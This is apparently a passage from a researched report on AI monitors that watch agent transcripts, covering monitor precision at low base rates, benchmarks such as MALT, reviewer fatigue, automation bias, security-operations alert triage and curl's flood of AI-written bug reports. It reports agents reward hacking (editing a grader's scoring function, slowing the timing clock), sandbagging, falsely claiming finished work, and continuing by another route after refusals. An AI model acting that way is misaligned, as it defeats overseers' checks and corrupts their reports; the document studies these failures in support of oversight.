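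Transcript length alone seems to affect suspicion scores. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) artificially lengthened transcripts of a simulated bank-transfer task. Above 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), standard monitors gave harmless transcripts higher suspicion scores than malicious ones. A company could therefore see more false alarms as its agents take on longer jobs, and if harmless transcripts really do score higher than malicious ones, changing the alarm threshold won't fix the problem.

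A change in users can change the base rate without changing the monitor's accuracy. On traffic like Zhang's public sessions, where 2% contain severe misbehavior, a monitor that catches 90% of those sessions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would have a precision of about 27%. At 0.1%, the rate of severe overselling in Transluce's own sessions, the same monitor at the same threshold would have a precision of 1.8%. One user was behind almost half of Zhang's severe evasion cases. If a similar user accounted for about half of a company's severe cases and then left, the base rate would fall from 2% to 1% and precision from 27% to 15%, and reviewers might think the monitor had got worse.

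New users can also bring a lot of activity that old settings were not designed for. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) cites a security vendor's figures, in which AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026 and only 5.8% were genuine risks. The figures don't show how much of the rise came from badly fitting settings and how much from increased AI use, and the vendor has a product to sell, but a precision of around 6% is about what the formula would give.

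### How well AI monitors do on labeled transcripts

Most tests of AI monitors contain a far higher share of misbehavior than a company would see in its traffic. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, pairs examples of misbehavior with harmless ones. This is a sensible way to measure true-positive and false-positive rates without reading a huge number of transcripts, but it doesn't show how low precision will be in use. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right on 93% of the examples in *RH-Detect*, which contains similar numbers of both kinds, with a false-positive rate of 2.2%. If only 0.1% of transcripts contained misbehavior, at most 4.4% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught every case.

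*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can tell from the first part of a run that an agent is heading for unethical behavior. When calculating precision, it assumes that 8% of runs are bad, a figure borrowed from the share of user requests that are malicious. A monitor passes if it catches at least 75% of the bad runs and at least 70% of its alerts are right. None of the models passed. A monitor that caught exactly 75% of the bad runs would need a false-positive rate of no more than about 2.8% to pass. If only 0.1% of runs were bad, the limit would be about 0.03%.

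MALT is probably the most useful public collection for this question. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had begun using AI monitors in its own evaluations without a reliable way to check them, so it built MALT and published it in October 2025. The collection contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. It focuses on two behaviors: reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting the task or its scoring instead of doing the work as intended, and sandbagging, which is deliberately performing worse than one can, for example to hide a dangerous ability.

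People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, of which 1,014 were harmless. METR thinks the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are harmless but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. Even a perfect monitor would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6% on them, so METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts. It set the false-positive rate at 5%, which was roughly what its researchers had time to handle during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

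We can learn little from these results about much stricter thresholds. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would be about one of the 1,014 harmless transcripts, too few to measure reliably. Many of the monitors also gave nearly every transcript either 0 or 10 out of 10, which leaves few thresholds to choose from. Some misses could not have been caught at any threshold. In one run, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster made the clock that timed it run a thousand times slower. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored the transcript 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers.

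The sandbagging result is weaker than the reward hacking result. METR found no serious, naturally occurring sandbagging, so it instructed a model to underperform and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the written reasoning. METR warns that such examples are often obvious and that some real sandbagging may leave no trace in a single transcript. The monitors also did noticeably worse on sandbagging when they couldn't see the agent's reasoning, which made little difference for reward hacking, presumably because the cheating is visible in the code.

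### The re-run with newer models

A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), using two of METR's original monitors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They changed METR's prompt as little as they could. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging. In one case that all of them caught, an agent discovered that it shared a software library with its grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

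Sandbagging detection had therefore barely improved on METR's 78%. Reward hacking detection rose more, from METR's 87% to 98% with GPT-5 in the re-run, according to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*. Newer models may not be the main reason, because GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor in 2025. Some of the gain probably comes from differences between the two tests. MALT has only 103 natural examples of reward hacking, so a handful of transcripts can move the result by several points.

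OpenTools also reports that the monitors would raise 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. That ratio depends on the base rate. If the false-positive rate was again 5%, between 3% and 4% of the transcripts contained misbehavior, a higher share than Zhang found for either behavior in public coding sessions. At a base rate of 0.1% and the same false-positive rate, a monitor that caught 98% of misbehavior would raise about 102,000 false alarms for the same 2,000 catches. The published ratio may therefore be about right for a company whose agents cheat often, but it greatly understates the false alarms at a company whose agents rarely cheat.

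Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested don't look feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. The arithmetic mostly supports them, because an estimate requires reading only a sample of the alerts. In the million-session example, people could read 2,000 randomly chosen alerts from the lower threshold in about 167 hours. They would find around 35 real cases, which implies roughly 900 true alerts that day, give or take 300. Dividing by the true-positive rate of 90% gives an estimate of 1,000 harmful sessions.

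The people are still necessary, though. A company might try to save those 167 hours by subtracting the false alarms it expects from the number of alerts. But if it assumed a false-positive rate of 5% when the real rate was 4.9%, it would overestimate the false alarms by about 1,000. That is more than the 900 true alerts, so it would conclude that its agents did no harm. The shortcut works much better when misbehavior is common. If the base rate were 4%, the same mistake would change the estimate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

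### Telling cheating from honest failure

Agents often fail without cheating, and a failed run can look a lot like a dishonest one because the agent may report success in both cases when the work isn't done. This confusion causes many false alarms, which should become less common if stronger monitors can tell the two apart.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied runs in which an agent claimed to have finished a task but hadn't, whether or not it meant to mislead. A simple statistical detector that flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs found 72% of these false successes, while the strongest AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13%. Half of the simple detector's flags were false alarms, even though these figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes, a base rate far above 0.1%.

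*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of weaker and stronger monitors. An agent had to check a list of orders against delivery records, and it could see a score based on the share of orders marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without checking them. It could also get the same undeserved score through honest mistakes, if it checked every order but got some quantities wrong. Kezendirane replayed each run to see whether the agent had used either trick, which gave reliable labels without guessing what the agent intended.

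Sixty runs included 14 attempts at cheating and 35 honest failures. A small monitor, Llama 3.1 8B, caught 13 of the 14 attempts with one prompt but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. With a more careful prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 attempts. Rewriting the prompt had only traded false alarms for missed attempts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 attempts and flagged 1 honest failure when given the more careful prompt and the same evidence.

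This result is encouraging, but the sample is small. One false alarm in 35 is consistent with a true rate from 1% to 15%, and even 1% would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms when real attempts are rare. All the runs came from one artificial task, and the two models differ in more than ability. A check with two fixed rules, one for each trick, did better than either model, catching all 14 attempts with one false alarm.

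The small monitor may also have raised false alarms on ordinary work in general, largely regardless of whether the agent failed. In a larger set of runs by another agent, it flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes with the first prompt.

Fixed rules can't catch a trick nobody has thought of, so Kezendirane also tested one that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. In 25 scripted runs, the agent completed extra orders that weren't part of the task, which raised the share of orders marked complete. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but flagged none of the runs, even when the prompt defined manipulation as anything that raised the score without real progress. The small monitor, given the full record of the agent's actions, flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar honest runs. But all of its explanations incorrectly described the agent as removing required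 orders from the list. A reviewer who checked and found no such removal could easily close a correct alert as a false alarm.

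## What happens to human reviewers as alerts pile up?

A reviewer can have enough time for every alert and still fall hours behind, because alerts arrive irregularly and some take longer than others. Suppose one reviewer needs five minutes for an average alert and can therefore judge 12 an hour, the rate that *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) uses for security analysts. The simplest queue model gives the average delay:

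Mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

An alert's time in the system runs from when the monitor raises it until the reviewer finishes with it. The service rate here is 12 alerts an hour.

| Alerts arriving per hour | Reviewer's spare time per hour | Mean time in the system | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 11 |
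| 11.8 | 1 minute | 5 hours | 59 |

When the rate rises from 11 alerts an hour to 11.8, the delay grows by four hours because the reviewer has almost no spare time left to clear sudden bursts of alerts.

In the model, alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. A single reviewer takes the alerts in order, never stops and never drops one. Real alerts often come in bursts, for example after a company switches AI models, and these bursts make the delays longer. Delays are shorter when review times vary less. If every alert took exactly five minutes to review, the mean time at 11 alerts an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of an hour. These are also long-run averages, and a queue this close to capacity can take many weeks to reach them, so a team may believe at first that it has enough reviewers.

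If more than 12 alerts arrive an hour, the formula no longer applies, because the delay has no stable average. At 13 an hour, the backlog grows by one alert an hour, and after 20 eight-hour days it contains 160 alerts, or more than 13 hours of work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

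The reviewer can easily prevent this by reading less of each transcript. Spending four minutes on an alert instead of five raises the service rate to 15 an hour. With 11.8 alerts arriving an hour, the mean time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review falls from five hours to 19 minutes. A manager who looks only at the length of the queue will see a great improvement, but the reviewer's judgments may get worse, and psychologists have studied several ways this can happen.

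### Attention during a long watch

In the Second World War, British airmen who searched for German submarines by radar missed more of them the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth designed. A pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second, and skipped a step about two or three dozen times an hour. Participants had to report each skip, some of them for two hours.

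According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the participants detected about 10% fewer skips after half an hour, and then got worse more slowly. Later experiments have often found the same pattern. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, concludes that performance usually drops steeply early in a task and then levels off or declines more gently.

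Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about what gets worse, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). Some think people become less able to tell a signal from its background. Others think people can still tell but become more reluctant to report a signal when they are unsure. That reluctance can be reasonable, since someone who has learned how rare signals are should want more evidence before reporting one. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while.

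Mackworth's participants recovered completely when they took a half-hour break after the first half hour. A telephone call urging them to try harder also produced a sharp improvement, but warning them in advance about a period of special danger had no effect. Klein and Feltmate treat the call as a useful interruption and say that urging people to pay attention had no effect. They also describe a later experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A team could apply these results by rotating its reviewers to other work every half hour.

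It is less clear how much this would help with alerts. A skipped step is gone in a second, but an alert remains until the reviewer opens it, and reading a transcript takes more thought than watching a pointer. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports mixed results for complex tasks. In some experiments with many displays, people's performance hardly declined over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout.

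*Face matching in a long task* tested a task closer to triage, in which participants judged whether one pair of faces after another showed the same person. Their accuracy on pairs that showed different people fell from just over 80% to about 50%, because they increasingly answered "same". Five-minute breaks made no measurable difference. If reviewers similarly become more likely to close alerts as they work, short breaks may not prevent it.

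### Missing what is rare

Reviewers also have to find something that rarely appears. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Wolfe and colleagues with the first study of this problem in visual cognition research, in 2005. They asked people to search for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

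This matters when choosing a threshold, because a lower threshold makes real cases a smaller share of the queue. If reviewers in the million-session example missed 30% of the true alerts at the lower threshold and 10% at the stricter one, the lower threshold would catch 90 more harmful sessions than the stricter one, instead of 300 more.

Some kinds of case can be rare even in a queue with plenty of real cases. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in 27% of cases, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Reviewers who see agents exaggerate their test results every day may therefore be good at spotting exaggeration but miss an agent that copies customer data to an outside server,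 which they might see once a year.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and measured how often their minds wandered. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only one worked. Slowing people down and adding a second person didn't help, as they might have if people missed targets because their attention drifted. People did detect more of the rare targets when the researchers inserted bursts of trials with many targets and told them after each trial whether they had been right, but they also raised more false alarms.

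A review team could do something similar by adding known harmful transcripts to the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. The team may already have such transcripts, because planting them is one way to measure a monitor's true-positive rate. But planted alerts take as long to read as real ones. In the queue model, if a reviewer already receives 11 alerts an hour, adding one every two hours raises the average time an alert spends waiting and being reviewed from one hour to two.

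### False alarms and approval fatigue

People can miss a rare target even when they try to find it, and after enough false alarms they may stop trying. *Cry Wolf* (2020), which introduced a platform for experiments on security analysts, says that intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%. It cites research from other fields showing that people perform worse when most alarms are false, but notes that few quantitative experiments had measured this in security analysts.

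Even a good reviewer can be tempted to ignore alerts when most of them are false. If 1.8% of alerts are real, a reviewer who closes all of them unread will be right about 98% of the time, and nobody may notice for months that the alerts went unread.

Approval requests from AI agents cause a similar problem, and here there is at least some evidence of the damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the action was approved automatically. Some of those users had turned on "YOLO mode", which lets the agent do anything without asking, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the request didn't show what the action would do. For example, a user who approves the command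 "python3 setup.py" allows whatever is in that script.

These numbers come only from cases that ended badly, so they don't measure how often automatic approval causes harm. They do show that the load can make people stop reviewing, which is worse than reviewing carelessly because a careless reviewer might still notice a command that deletes a whole folder.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against reading repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A company that exempts an action from review because people have approved it 500 times may be relying on approvals that nobody thought about. Refusing requests doesn't always reduce the load. After one practitioner refused several, the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit.

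### When an AI has already said "safe"

Automation bias is easiest to measure when the machine is wrong. *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian article about AI in security operations, reported in October that analysts missed three times as many attacks when an AI had told them an item was safe. That figure very probably comes from a Microsoft experiment a year earlier, which *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes in detail.

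Bono recruited 167 security analysts to classify 25 emails each as malicious or harmless. A control group of 52 worked without AI. Another 56 saw the verdict of Microsoft's AI agent on each email, with a short written explanation. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order, suspicious ones first, but didn't know an AI was involved.

The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the experiment, so Bono invented some. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly labeled harmless, with an explanation taken from a similar harmless email. Of the analysts who saw this false verdict, 46% (about 26 of 56) missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group (about 9 of 52).

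The analysts had some reason to trust the agent, because Bono had told them that its "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, which was true of the queue they saw. Trusting it also made them more accurate on the harmless emails. They judged 86% of these harmless, compared with 65% in the control group. Across the 19 harmless emails in a queue, each analyst raised about four fewer false alarms, but missed 0.29 more attacks. The "not malicious" verdicts therefore did more harm than good if a missed attack is worse than about 14 false alarms. It probably is, since analysts spent about a minute on an average email.

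Analysts did not simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts. When the agent wrongly labeled an email malicious, they agreed 54% of the time, while the control group wrongly flagged the same emails 48% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Analysts also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did.

This is fairly good news for people who review alerts, because the monitor has already called those items suspicious. The danger is greater for people who check items the monitor has cleared. A company needs these checks to find out how much its monitor misses, and it should probably hide the monitor's score from the people who do them. Telling them how accurate the monitor is may not be enough. The analysts who saw the false verdict had that information, and 46% of them still missed the attack.

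Bono instead concludes that analysts add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, so the agent should close those emails itself. That would save time, but 54% of the analysts who saw the false verdict still caught the attack, and they would have missed it if the agent had closed the email.

### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as their load grows, sending them more items could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this possibility with a simulation. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, and chose many of them because they were hard to judge. Of these, Turan labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. An automated guard, which combined fixed rules with an AI model, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below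 a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, which Turan calls the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with every further review until it reaches 20%. A dangerous action can therefore get through in two ways. The guard can let it run, or the guard can send it to a reviewer who is too tired to stop it. Turan tried many thresholds to find which one let through the smallest share of dangerous actions:

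| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, sending the reviewer every action was less safe than sending about two thirds to three quarters of them. With a reviewer who never tired, Turan's guard did best by sending almost everything, because it was poor at judging these actions and Turan counted letting a forbidden action through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

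This simulation had no human participants. Turan assumed that reviewers tire and chose how fast, and the result follows from that assumption, as the paper says. The simulation shows what fatigue would do if it worked this way, but it can't show whether real reviewers follow the curve or what their capacity is.

The figures of 64% and 72% also depend on the test set. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's test were dangerous, so even a perfect guard would have sent about that share of all actions to the reviewer. In ordinary traffic, where perhaps one session in a thousand is harmful, the safest share to send for review could be far smaller.

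The simulated reviewer in Turan's model never recovers, whereas Mackworth's participants did after a half-hour break. A company can also divide the work among several people. In the model, five reviewers who could each handle 25 actions would judge all 125 without a mistake, and sending every action for review would then be the safest policy. The model is therefore better evidence for limiting how much each person reviews in one sitting than for any particular percentage.

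Turan also tested how much reviewers would agree about which actions are risky, using three AI personas in place of people. One was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. The personas had instructions to differ in temperament, so some disagreement was to be expected. Human reviewers might agree more or less.

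### Measurements of strain

To replace Turan's assumed curve with a measured one, researchers would have to watch people review agents' actions for hours and record when their mistakes increase. The closest experiments from 2026 are much too short for this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) examined the workload, decision times and confidence of 80 unpaid volunteers as they approved or denied an agent's actions, but each volunteer made only 12 decisions. That may be enough for the experiment's purpose, which was to compare four ways of presenting the evidence, from a conventional request to one that linked an action with earlier steps and showed their combined consequences.

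*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) covered 18 actions by an assistant in one simulated day. Some participants had to allow or deny every action, others let the assistant decide when to ask, and a third group wrote standing rules first. The simulated day took about 15 minutes. Bono's analysts, who had a financial reason to hurry, took a little over 20 minutes for their 25 emails.

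Detections by Mackworth's participants had fallen by about 10% after half an hour of watching, so sessions this short could miss much of any decline. The sessions also test people who have just started, while an employer needs to know how reviewers perform late in a shift, months into the job. A company could measure this by planting known cases at different times in its reviewers' shifts and counting how many they catch. It could then set the threshold to match its reviewers' actual capacity.

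### Paying people to stay alert

Even a well-rested reviewer needs a reason to check carefully. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of theoretical work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, argues that the pay needed to keep reviewers careful rises sharply as AI improves, because they spend nearly all their effort confirming correct work when the system is almost always right.

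An invented example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of a careful check at $1. The employer can't easily tell a careful approval from a careless one, so it pays only for errors caught. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus per error has to be $20 if one output in 20 is wrong, and $1,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong. The employer still pays an average of $1 per check, but at the lower error rate a reviewer who judges 12 outputs an hour would typically wait about two weeks for a bonus, and could easily wait a month. Most people would want higher pay in exchange for such an uncertain income.

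Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organization might rationally delay a better system, do without human checks and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a *less* reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. They see more promise in systems with predictable weaknesses, since people can focus on the cases where the AI is likely to fail. Their argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of how people behave. Some reviewers will check carefully out of professional pride, but according to Wharton's summary, professional norms alone are unlikely to sustain attention when the AI rarely fails.

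As AI agents become more reliable, harmful sessions become rarer, so at the same alert threshold a larger share of alerts is false and staying vigilant takes more effort. Reducing the monitor's false alarms has the opposite effect, because reviewers find real cases more often and have more reason to look. If agents improve faster than the monitors that watch them, reviewing alerts will become duller even as the number of alerts falls.

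## What has alert triage done to security teams?

Security analysts were sorting automated alerts long before companies had AI agents to monitor. They do it for whole shifts and for years, and the short experiments on reviewers don't cover work of that length. Most of them work in a security operations center (SOC), the unit that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. Some organizations staff their own center, and others hire a company that monitors systems for many customers.

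### From sensor to closed case

Suppose an employee's laptop starts sending data to an unfamiliar address at night. The firewall logs the connection, an intrusion detection system compares the traffic with known attack patterns, and the antivirus program reports a strange file. All three tools send their records to a central system called a SIEM (security information and event management), which converts them to a common format and applies detection rules, many of them written by the SOC's own staff. One rule might raise an alert only if the odd connection and the strange file come from the same machine. The SIEM then gives the alert a priority.

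A front-line analyst opens the alert, follows a written procedure called a playbook, and finds out what the laptop is for and who uses it. The analyst then either closes the alert or escalates it to a senior analyst or an incident responder, who investigates, disconnects the laptop from the network if necessary, and closes the case. Engineers maintain the sensors, and analysts review old alerts to find rules that fire too often.

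Even when analysts escalate a correct alert, nobody may act on it. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Target's new $1.6 million detection tool had flagged the malware, and its SOC in Bangalore had escalated the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say switching it off is common, because teams that see many false alarms don't want a tool to interrupt the business without their approval.

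### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, who came from seven security operations centers, five of them in Britain. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false positives, and 18 thought automated systems couldn't do even the preliminary analysis alone. Some large enterprises received over 100,000 raw alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely. One participant said 1 in 100, and another said 50 in 200.

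The study's title comes from an analyst who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still had to look at them. But the interviewees used "false positive" to mean either a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security has happened, or a benign trigger, where the rule worked as intended but the activity is legitimate or the organization has accepted it. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java raises many correct alerts at a company that knowingly runs them.

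Some cases are hard to classify. One customer sold a product called a "drop table", which is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale raised an alert for a database attack. The team couldn't turn off the detection rule because it also caught real attacks.

Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% were mostly benign triggers. That may well be right, but nobody counted the alerts, so the conclusion rests on the experience of a few analysts. The distinction is still useful because a better detector can remove false alarms but not benign triggers. Somebody has to know what the organization permits to recognize those. One team investigated a surge of unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling the SOC. Another spent time on heavy traffic between a customer and a second company before learning that the customer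 had just bought that company.

The password alert in the invented example was also a benign trigger, and a more intelligent monitor reading the same transcript would probably have flagged it too.

Outsourcing makes such facts harder to get, because the analysts see only what the customer shares. It also gives them a reason to escalate too many alerts. Interviewees described analysts who feared fines or looking incompetent and so sent doubtful alerts to the customer, who then had to check them. A company that buys AI monitoring as a service could have the same problem if the contract penalizes missed cases but not false alarms.

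### How many alerts go unread

The best independent count of alerts comes from the SOC of a US supercomputing center with more than 17,000 users. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) counted 115 million network alerts there over four years, from 2018 to 2022, or about 79,000 a day. The center recorded 227 true attacks between 2002 and 2022, about one a month. Nobody could read 79,000 alerts a day, so software has to discard or group nearly all of them before analysts see any. Some of the alerts are for attack attempts, which are real attacks that failed. These alerts are correct but may need no response.

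The recent figures on uninvestigated alerts come from companies that sell remedies. Davison (2026), in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, reports a survey of 250 professionals for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for security operations centers. Respondents said they left 28% of alerts uninvestigated and spent about 75 minutes on an average investigation. More than a quarter of their organizations received over 500 alerts a day. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 500 alerts at 75 minutes each would take 625 hours a day, the work of about 100 analysts. Either most alerts get only a quick look, or the busiest teams leave far more than 28% uninvestigated.

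The survey also found that 40% of organizations had turned off detection rules, or considered it, because they couldn't investigate the resulting alerts. This is plausible, given what Alahmadi's analysts said about rules that fire too often for anyone to review. Turning off a rule shortens the queue, but the team then misses any attacks that only that rule would have caught.

Evidence on staff turnover is weaker still. Security Magazine reported a 2022 industry survey in which 62% of respondents said alert fatigue had contributed to turnover. The survey collected opinions about why colleagues left and did not count departures. Analysts' complaints about tedious work make the link believable, but its size is unknown.

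### What AI triage has changed so far

Only two of Alahmadi's 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the study describes SOCs before AI triage. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a 2026 literature survey, covers 87 core studies of AI that filters alerts, ranks them, links related ones or adds written context, and finds persistent gaps. Much less is known about how a team's hours, closed cases and missed attacks change after it starts using one of these tools.

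In the Prophet survey, 72% of the organizations that already used AI said it had cut investigation time by at least 25%, and 18% said by more than half. These are customers' own estimates, published by a seller. Even if they are right, the time saved may not free up any staff. If a team has time to investigate 72% of its alerts, cutting the time per alert by a quarter lets the same staff investigate 96%. The team misses fewer alerts but works the same hours, so it doesn't produce the savings a finance department would expect. Only a minority of respondents seemed to expect smaller teams, since 57% predicted that roles would change without job losses and another 9% predicted growth.

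People also have to check the AI. In *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams*, Maundrill (2026) reports on a survey of 168 security leaders, only 8% of whom would let AI make security decisions without human approval. Filigran, another vendor, ran the survey at a trade show. In Bono's experiment, nearly half of the analysts missed an attack that an AI had labeled harmless, which suggests that human approval may catch fewer AI mistakes than the leaders think.

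### curl's bug bounty

The clearest record of how machine-made reports affect the people who check them comes from curl, a project outside the SOC. Curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and almost everything else that goes online. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and still a lead developer, has described the reports it receives in unusual detail on his blog, from the end of the project's bug bounty to *The pressure* (2026), a post about the strain on the team.

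From 2019, curl's bug bounty paid over $100,000 in rewards to people who reported a total of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 that share fell below 5%, as people sent in AI-written reports about functions that didn't exist and crashes that had never happened.

The team of seven still received only three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025) in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. But several members usually looked at each report, and assessing one could take from hours to days. At those rates, the team found a real vulnerability at most about once every five weeks. Stenberg wrote that the fake reports took a serious mental toll and were sometimes slow to debunk.

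The project tried to discourage the senders. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, curl asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. It banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and shamed them in public, which helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports. This part of curl's trouble came mainly from people seeking rewards, whereas an AI monitor inside a company isn't paid for its alerts.

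### When the reports became accurate

The fake reports largely went away, but the work grew. By April, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, 15% to 16% of reports were again confirmed as vulnerabilities, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. By May, the team was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Halfway through a release cycle, it already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Stenberg was spending almost all of his time on them, and his wife voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

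A team can close a report about a function that doesn't exist once somebody has looked for the function. An accurate report takes much more work because the team has to reproduce the problem, decide whether an attacker could use it, write a patch, work out which version introduced the flaw, and publish an advisory. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, slides for a talk in October, Stenberg (2026) put the assessment at hours to days per report and noted that better reports take longer. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. He listed more than two dozen other projects with the same overload, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel.

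The slides also quote an estimate from Contrast Security, a vendor, for one company's program of 1.8 million lines. An AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, excluding fixes. That figure assumes half an hour per finding, which is low by curl's standards.

Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that ignoring anything written by AI, as people sometimes advised him to do, would leave users exposed because the reports were now typically correct. curl also could not reject every minor flaw. Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that the international system that numbers known vulnerabilities has an appeals process, so if curl refused to register a real one, somebody else would.

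In late October, about ten new reports arrived each day for several days. Even at two hours each, that is 20 hours of work a day. The project responded by handling all but the most serious reports in public so that outsiders could help. Stenberg conceded that each report would take no less work, and that making reports public would give attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws described in them.

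### Project Glasswing's queue

Some of these reports came from Anthropic. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, shows how far the most serious findings had got:

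| Findings that the model rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Found | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real vulnerabilities | 1,587 |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |

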